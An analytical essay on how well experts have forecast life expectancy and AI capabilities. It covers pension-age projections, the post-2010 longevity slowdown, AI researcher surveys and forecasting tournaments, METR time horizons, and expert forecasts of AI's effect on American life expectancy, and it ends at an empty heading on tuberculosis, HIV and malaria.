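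Official UK projections of life expectancy at 65 have fallen since 2014. In the 2014-based projections, a man reaching 65 in 2025 could expect to live another 22.5 years, allowing for future improvements in mortality. The ONS now gives 20.0 years for a man who was 65 in 2024. For women, the figure has fallen from 24.6 to 22.7. Pensions end up underfunded when forecasts are too low, and employers and taxpayers set aside more than they need to when forecasts are too high.

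Life expectancy also affects when people can start drawing the State Pension. After the Pensions Commission reported, the government introduced legislation to raise the pension age to 68 by 2046. *Life expectancy and healthy ageing*, a chapter of the official *Pension Trends* series, reported that under the ONS's more optimistic 2010-based assumptions, life expectancy at pension age would now rise slightly faster than the pension age itself.

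At the last review of the pension age, the government used a rule that limits the share of adult life people spend drawing the pension. Under this rule, a small revision to life expectancy can move the date of a pension-age increase by many years. The ONS expects men's life expectancy at 65 to rise by 2.0 years between 2024 and 2049, or 0.08 years per calendar year. If it lowered the whole projection by one year, men would reach any given life expectancy about 12 years later, and the rule would delay the increase by roughly as long.

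## The slowdown in longevity gains since 2010

Life expectancy has risen more slowly since about 2010 in most rich countries, including Britain. Some researchers who predicted a plateau decades ago now consider themselves vindicated. They may have been early rather than wrong, depending on whether they predicted that gains would slow or that life expectancy would stop rising at a certain level.

Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.33 years in 2025, still the highest of any country's women, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. Their life expectancy passed 85 in 2002 and has risen only about 2.3 years since. That is 0.1 year per calendar year, less than half the slope of the best-practice line. It is now slightly below its 2020 level.

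American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). But CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024* notes that it had already come close to 79 in 2014, before falling below 76.5 in 2021. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025. By the Gompertz rule, that adds nearly half a year to life expectancy. Andrew Stokes, who studies mortality at Boston University, told Scientific American that the recovery from Covid-19 hides an older stagnation, which he attributes partly to high blood pressure and obesity.

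### Olshansky's second test

In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues judged a life expectancy above 85 implausible. In 2024 he and a new group of colleagues returned to the question in the journal *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight longest-lived countries (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), as well as Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains slowed in all of these places except South Korea and Hong Kong, where large gains came late. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* gives the average gain as about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 and 1.5 in the 2010s, with almost none in the United States.

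Olshansky also calculated that preventing every death before age 50 would add at most 1.5 years to life expectancy in these places. Any large gain therefore has to come from people over 50 living longer, and he argues that medicine cannot produce such a gain without slowing aging.

He called the results "a definitive yes" to his 1990 hypothesis, which is only partly true. He had predicted that gains would slow even if medicine advanced faster, and they did slow. But life expectancy for women has passed his limit of 85 in Japan, South Korea and Spain, in Japan by more than two years. For Japanese men and women together it is about 84.3, so the limit still holds there if it applies to whole populations. A gain of 1.5 years per decade would also add 7.5 years if it continued for 50 years, so it is not a plateau.

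The statistical offices that projected a plateau have a weaker claim to have been right but early. By 2025 life expectancy for Swedish men had almost reached the 82.6 years that Statistics Sweden once projected for 2050. It was also above the 1990s trend, which gives about 81.6 years for 2025 if extended in a straight line, and Statistics Sweden had projected slower gains than that trend. The offices that expected no gains after 2010 or 2015 were further off. By the time the slowdown came, life expectancy in most of these countries had already passed the level at which the offices expected it to stop.

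### How many of today's children will reach 100

The two camps disagree most about the chance of living to 100. In 2009 Kaare Christensen, James Vaupel and two colleagues forecast that most babies born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100 if past progress continued. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher repeated the forecast, with the same condition, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* in 2021. Olshansky and colleagues put the chance at 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys born in 2019, according to Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century*. Their highest figures were 12.8% and 4.4%, for Hong Kong, and their American figures were 3.1% and 1.3%.

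Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about future death rates. Christensen and colleagues assumed that death rates would keep falling, while Olshansky's forecast for newborns appears to be a period figure, based on 2019 death rates. His figures for American girls and boys average 2.2%, and he told the Associated Press that a little over 2% of Americans reached 100 in 2019. His Hong Kong figures average 8.6%, and he gave about 9% for 2019.

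The Gompertz curve shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a share S₀ of newborns would reach 100 at today's death rates, and that death rates at every age then fall by a proportion r each year. The share who reach 100 becomes

S = S₀^k, with k = [β/(β − r)] × e^(−100r)

Here k is the total risk of death that these children face up to age 100, divided by the risk they would face at today's rates. With β = 0.10 and S₀ = 5.1%, the results are:

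| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Girls born in 2019 who reach 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 1.0% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 46% |
| 2.0% | 60% |

Olshansky expects fewer than 15% of women to reach 100 in most countries, which corresponds to death rates falling by about 0.5% a year. For a majority to reach 100, death rates would have to fall by about 1.7% a year. By his own estimate, life expectancy rose by 1.5 years per decade in the 2010s, which corresponds to death rates falling by about 1.5% a year. If that decline applied at every age for the rest of the century, nearly half of these women would reach 100.

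Death rates have not fallen equally fast at every age. American women's risk of dying at 85 halved from 14% to 7% between 1950 and 2017, a fall of about 1% a year. Their risk at 95 fell from 31% to 22%, or about 0.5% a year. On a Gompertz curve, almost two-thirds of the accumulated risk up to age 100 comes after 90, so slow progress among people in their nineties greatly reduces the share who reach 100. Vaupel and colleagues found that progress in the nineties was speeding up in some countries but saw little change after 100. They accept that life expectancy will not rise to 100 unless death rates at those ages can be reduced substantially. On this evidence, the share of today's girls who reach 100 will probably be well above 5% but below half.

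### People born between 1939 and 2000

Period life expectancy can fall temporarily during an epidemic or a war without much effect on how long any generation lives. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoids this problem by forecasting cohort life expectancy in 23 rich countries. For each birth year from 1939 to 2000, it combines the death rates people had already experienced with forecasts of the rest from six methods, including Lee–Carter and the UN's 2024 projections.

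Among women born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 year with each year of birth. If that had continued, women born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. Under the six forecasting methods, the gains were only 0.22 to 0.29 year, 37% to 52% slower, and no cohort reached an average of 100. In the median country the slowdown was 44% to 58%.

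Over half of the slowdown came from smaller reductions in deaths before age 5. Swiss cohorts gained 0.52 year per year of birth in the earlier period and 0.20 in the later one. Of the 0.32 difference, 0.17 came from deaths before age 5 and another 0.05 from deaths between 5 and 20. These two contributions involve no forecasting, because everyone in the study had already reached 20. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future pace of mortality decline at all ages, the later Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to only 0.32 year. Few children were dying by the end of the century, so reducing child deaths further could add little.

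The forecasts for older ages are less certain. When the researchers tested five of the methods on cohorts born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy was already known, several forecast too low. Lee–Carter was off by an average of 2.4 years for the leading country. Its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts were 3.0 years below the old trend, so the same error again would explain about four-fifths of that gap. The most accurate method was off by 0.4 year, and its forecasts were still 2.8 years below the trend. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but the agreement of six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on past declines in death rates.

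The old cohort trend was also a poor standard to judge future gains by. Suppose period life expectancy kept rising by 0.243 year per calendar year, as the best-practice line requires, entirely through lower adult mortality. Someone born a year later would gain 0.243 year. Living longer would take her into later years with lower death rates, which would add 0.243² year, and so on. The total is

0.243 / (1 − 0.243) ≈ 0.32 year

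per year of birth. So even if the optimists were right about the best-practice line, cohort gains would still be about 30% slower than the 0.46 of the early twentieth century. Andrade and colleagues give good reason to abandon the old cohort trend, but much of the slowdown they found would also occur in the optimists' scenario.

### Where gains slowed, and why

The disappearance of child deaths cannot explain the slowdown since 2010, because these deaths were already rare in the 1990s. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for its source in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. They ranked the regions by life expectancy each year and calculated how many days of life expectancy each group gained per calendar year:

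| Regions | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Life expectancy gains slowed most in the bottom tenth of regions. In the 1990s these regions had been catching up, especially in eastern Germany after reunification, as better treatment and prevention of heart disease reached them. They lost that source of fast gains once part of the gap had closed, but that does not explain why they then fell behind the leading regions again.

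Bonnet and colleagues describe the gains in the leading regions as stable and see them as support for the view that human life expectancy has not reached its limits. The evidence is better for men than for women. The best-practice line for women rises by about 89 days a year, and women in the top tenth of regions gained only half of that in the 2010s. The regions that led in the 1990s also slowed down, and others replaced them in the top tenth. Western inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. A region can rise partly because healthier, richer people move in, which doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

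A better argument against a nearby limit is that progress slowed more between ages 55 and 74 than between 75 and 84, where a biological limit should have more effect. Women's risk of dying between 55 and 74 fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s, and the annual decline for men slowed from 2.0% to 1.2%. Between 75 and 84, the risk fell by about 1.4% a year for both sexes in the 2010s, close to the pace of the 1990s.

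In parts of Germany, the risk of dying between ages 55 and 74 rose towards the end of the period. Bonnet and colleagues suspect that women in the west took up smoking later than women elsewhere and are now dying from it. For men in the east, they point to the lasting effects of living through the economic upheaval of the early 1990s when young. Other possible contributors are alcohol, poor diet, inactivity and the 2008 financial crisis, after which growth became concentrated in large cities. The study did not include causes of death, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

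Earlier research found that much of the slowdown in the English-speaking countries other than Ireland came from stagnating or rising mortality among young and middle-aged adults. In the United States, drug deaths rose, and deaths from heart disease and stroke stopped falling as they had before. Drug deaths have since declined, which is one reason for the record life expectancy in 2024, but heart disease is a much larger cause of death and will matter more for future gains.

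Bonnet and colleagues compare this slowdown to the false alarm of the 1960s, and think advances against cancer or dementia could end it as the fall in heart disease ended the earlier one. But today's researchers are not much better placed than those of the 1960s to predict where the next gains will come from.

### The 2017 forecast for 2030

The optimists have also made forecasts that now look wrong. Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries*, combined 21 statistical models to forecast life expectancy in 2030. They withheld the last 13 years of each country's data, tested how well each model predicted them, and gave more weight to models with smaller average errors. A model with an average error of one year received 37% of the weight of a model with no error.

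The result that drew most attention was a 57% chance that South Korean women's life expectancy would pass 90 by 2030, and a 90% chance that it would pass 86.7. It is now 86.6. It will probably pass the lower mark, but to reach 90 it would have to rise 3.4 years in about five years. Between 1985 and the time of the forecast it had risen 3.7 years per decade, and even at that pace reaching 90 would take another nine years.

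The method had done well in testing. For forecasts 22 years ahead, its average error was 0.68 years for women and 1.09 for men, and its 90% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time for women and 84% for men. But the headline forecast was for South Korea, the country with the steepest recent trend, and Kontis and colleagues saw no sign that this trend was slowing. Countries that are catching up often slow down as they approach the leaders, so the average error across many countries is a weak guide to the error in such a case.

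Their forecasts for other countries were mixed. They correctly expected the United States to make some of the smallest gains. They expected the same of Sweden, but Swedish men now have the world's highest male life expectancy. They also gave a 35% chance that Japanese women's life expectancy would stagnate or fall by 2030, even though Japan had led the world for decades.

The forecasts that Vaupel and colleagues published in 2021 will be harder to meet. Their six extrapolation methods put Japanese women's life expectancy in 2050 at between 91.1 and 97.3 years. Reaching that range from the 2025 level would require an average gain of 0.15 to 0.40 years per calendar year. Japan's official forecast of 90.4, which they showed alongside their own, would require 0.12, still slightly more than the pace since 2002.

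### What the data could show by 2035

Nobody will know for decades whether most children born since 2000 will reach 100, since the oldest of them will be only 35 in 2035. But the two camps also expect different things of the next ten years. If Japanese women keep the record, their life expectancy in 2035 would be:

| Assumption from 2025 | Life expectancy in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Best-practice pace, 0.243 year a year | 89.8 |
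| Pace of the 2010s in Olshansky's countries, 0.15 | 88.8 |
| Japan's own pace since 2002, 0.10 | 88.3 |
| No further gain | 87.3 |

A gap of 2.5 years between the first and last rows would be too large for one unusual year to explain. The middle rows are only half a year apart, and a single bad influenza season could blur that difference, so an average over several years would be a better test. If another country takes the lead, its figure should be used instead.

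Death rates between ages 55 and 74 would help identify the cause of the slowdown. If smoking among particular generations of German women explains much of it, death rates for women in this age range should fall faster as those generations pass 74 and women who smoked less replace them. If the cause is obesity, which is also common among younger people, the slow progress should continue and perhaps spread to older ages.

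Olshansky's argument depends most on how fast death rates after 90 fall. If the decline stays near 0.5% a year, few of today's children will reach 100, while a sustained decline above 1.5% a year would make the 2009 forecast plausible again. The number of centenarians is a poor measure of this decline. Japan had 107,677 centenarians in September 2026, nearly 8% more than a year earlier, according to Japan Today's *Number of centenarians in Japan tops 100,000 for 1st time*. But that number also depends on how many babies were born a century ago and how many of them survived to old age, and it can keep growing even if death rates after 90 do not fall.

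## How well experts have forecast AI capabilities

Most AI forecasts on record date from 2016 or later. Since then, experts have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, language and code. Some prominent people in the industry have made the opposite mistake, predicting achievements that did not arrive by the dates they gave. Many of the forecasts concern benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

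### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) describes how it worked. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Over four months they made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

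By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
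| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious on every question, and the superforecasters were more so. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been too cautious on every question.

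The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least 30. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both, which helps explain why the two groups had almost the same accuracy overall.

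Forecasts about the more distant future were harder to interpret. Superforecasters put the arrival of "advanced AI" at 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The AI experts, only nine of whom answered, put it at 2046. To count, a single system had to pass as human in a two-hour test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems and learn a difficult video game quickly.

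Participants' answers also depended on how the organisers asked. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, would arrive by 2070. But about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years, which is almost the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of long-run dangers, so nobody can yet use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run forecast to trust.

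### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. She received 352 replies. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median answers with events up to 2023 and found them surprisingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later, and the researchers had correctly named 2023 as the year AI would write a good high school history essay.

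Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different respondents. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range respondents considered 90% likely. Some had already happened by the time of the survey, such as beating champions at poker, which respondents forecast for 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within three months, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

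A few of the milestones show how uneven the errors were:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
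| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2016 survey forecast involved text, speech, code and video. Those overdue by 2023 included a physical chore and several games. The largest error was in mathematics, where the 2016 forecast was 40 years too late and the 2022 forecast was 11 years too late.

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem instead of working out a date. If so, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. A habit of answering "about six years" would have produced good forecasts in 2016 and poor ones in 2022, so on this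 account the 2016 researchers were partly lucky.

In 2016 Grace asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view.

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The median forecast for when machines would beat humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Researchers do revise their forecasts after large events, but this revision came after AI had already passed milestones they had expected to be years away.

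### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict several results for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later reviewed the 421 sets of answers. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, so the starting figures changed:

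| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

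The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On FrontierMath, forecasting was much easier for people who answered after o3 than for those who had seen only the 2% score. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and rival models might have scored higher.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the reasons some respondents gave. Many said the tasks were hard without checking how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest their models could help hackers. Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because they expected scores to keep climbing until the benchmark was nearly solved.

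These respondents were far from typical. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The forecasts that were about right on benchmarks therefore came from an unusually bullish group. But within that group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

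Their forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark scores were less accurate. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological danger from medium to high, and it did. They also expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Epoch AI thinks poorer data on such outcomes may explain some of these errors.

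### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, in June 2025. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Panellists also forecast life expectancy and economic growth.

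One early question described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but changes little. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario, 23% to the rapid one and about half to a moderate scenario between them.

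These percentages may be forecasts of how panellists will vote, not probabilities that each scenario will happen. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist who is fairly sure that 30% will choose the rapid scenario would enter 30%, even if they thought it very unlikely that most people would choose it.

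*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's main estimate of longer timelines, made in spring 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

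Opinions had also shifted modestly in nine months. The institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of past technologies, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

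### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

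AI solved two of them about a year later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a point where the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, fail. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal AI system. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

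Neither result refutes the 60% forecast. The panel gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, which includes every earlier year, and a solution came. The forecast could have been reasonable even if none had come by 2040, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. One event can't show whether 60% was the right number, and it would be hard to rule out 40% or 90% too.

The earlier dates are more informative. Together the three medians imply how likely the panel thought each period was:

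| First solution | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 40% |
| After 2040, or never | 40% |

The first solution arrived in the period to which the panel gave only a 10% chance. If another forecaster had given a 50% chance to a solution by 2027, the outcome would have been five times as likely under that forecast as under the panel's. Anyone who had trusted the two equally should then give the bolder forecaster five times as much weight on this subject. The outcome counts against the panel's median, though an event with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

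The institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved that November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Multiplying the 10% forecasts for the two solutions would overstate how surprising they were together, because both came from the same jump in AI's mathematical ability.

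Some of the panel's caution may have come from the prize rules rather than from doubts about AI's mathematical ability. At least two years must pass between publication and the award, and many experts with low forecasts thought this made an official solution by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible. Others thought the problems needed new concepts that current AI could not produce, a view that has held up poorly. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

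### Extending the trend

If experts are often too cautious, a forecaster could extend the recent trend instead. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extension. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting fast-moving AI benchmarks.

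A better test for AI is the task length measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people complete a set of software tasks and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed about four times in five on tasks that take a person two hours. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no maximum, so a trend can continue without reaching a ceiling.

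In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster than that in the most recent year or so. The LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026 gave panellists a starting point of 1.5 hours at 80% success and asked for the longest horizon by the end of the year. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = 1.5 × 2^(t/d)

Over about 8.4 months, a doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours, and one of four months gives 6.4 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, almost exactly matching the slower, longer-run trend.

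Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the panel's figure for the year. For that figure to hold, progress would have to nearly stop for more than seven months. A single measurement is noisy because it rests on a limited number of tasks, and new models arrive in jumps. But the faster recent trend now looks like the better guide for 2026, and even that trend would not have reached 3.1 hours until August.

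The panel's longer-range forecast differs from both trends. The median expert expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months on the seven-month trend, so the eight-hour horizon would arrive in 2027. The experts' two medians instead imply that the doubling time would be seven months in 2026 and then lengthen to roughly three years.

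Progress may slow, for example because computing power runs short or tasks become harder to train on. METR could also run out of tasks long enough to measure further progress. But the experts' forecast, like the official mortality projections in Britain and America, shows the recent pace continuing briefly and then fading.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. By 2025, neither forecast was close to true in everyday practice. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

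Both forecasts mixed a capability with its use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. A driverless car company, for example, has to win over one city and one regulator at a time.

Some early forecasts were about capabilities alone. In December 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Hinton's forecast, a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce that year. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, that AI would win a gold medal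 at the mathematics olympiad. The website collects bold predictions that attracted attention, so its 20% success rate does not describe expert opinion in general.

Leaders of AI companies still forecast much faster progress than the panel. In January 2025 Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a longer estimate of five to ten years. The panel's strict definition explains some of the gap between these forecasts and its median of 2050, but it hardly explains a difference of two decades.

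AI company leaders can more easily raise money, hire researchers and attract customers if they forecast that their product will soon transform the economy. They also see unreleased models before anyone else, so they may be confident because they know more. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each explains their confidence.

The panel is a partial check because laboratory staff answer without their company's name attached. Its industry members forecast much the same as its economists, computer scientists and policy experts. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to detect a moderate difference between laboratory staff and everyone else. The evidence for forecasts of unusually fast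 progress is therefore about chief executives and may not apply to their employees.

Forecasts from inside AI labs have also been too cautious. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set its new model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and the model solved Navier–Stokes within a week. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

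## Forecasts of what AI will do to health and length of life

In June and July 2026, LEAP's experts made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and they expected Americans in 2100 to live about ten years longer if progress is rapid.

American period life expectancy is now about 79 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects it to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

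### American life expectancy in 2100

The table compares these forecasts with the past. The last column uses the Gompertz rule. It leaves out the first row because part of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, which the rule does not cover.

| Case | Years gained in 77 years | Gain per year | Yearly fall in death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946–2023 | 13 | 0.17 | – |
| Slow AI progress, 2023–2100 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
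| Rapid AI progress, 2023–2100 | 16 | 0.21 | 2.1% |
| Best-practice line for women | 18.7 | 0.24 | 2.4% |

Even in the rapid case, Americans would gain years more slowly than the world's longest-lived women did between 1840 and 2000.

The experts may be anchoring. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days, yet they expect life expectancy to rise only about a fifth faster than it did after 1946. The same panel was too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. In its slow scenario, American life expectancy in 2100 is less than a year above Japan's current 84.3 years.

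Death rates are a fairer basis for comparison than years of life, because few Americans now die young. From 1954 to 2024, death rates fell by an average of about 0.8% a year for both men and women, according to the Social Security Administration. The slow case continues that trend. The rapid case requires death rates to fall more than two and a half times as fast for 77 years, which would leave each at about a fifth of today's level. US death rates have fallen by around 2% a year only for short periods, such as 1968 to 1982.

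The fall would also have to be steeper than 2.1% if AI's effects arrive late. Suppose life expectancy follows the slow path until 2045, when new treatments start reaching large numbers of patients. It would then have to rise by 0.26 years per calendar year to reach 95 by 2100, slightly above the best-practice pace. So the rapid forecast seems to reflect forecasters' considered judgment about how hard late gains are more than anchoring. It could still be too low, since AI would have 70 more years to improve after 2030 and nobody can say much about what medicine will be like by 2100.

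The panellists' written reasons mostly concerned who would benefit. Many expected the gains to go disproportionately to richer Americans, while optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways everyone could afford. Others argued that the United States could catch up with Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, notes that the country has dropped from the middle to the bottom of a group of rich countries over the past 40 years, and suggests that weight-loss drugs might help it recover. Catching up with Japan would produce most of the gain in the slow case without any help from AI.

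### Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria

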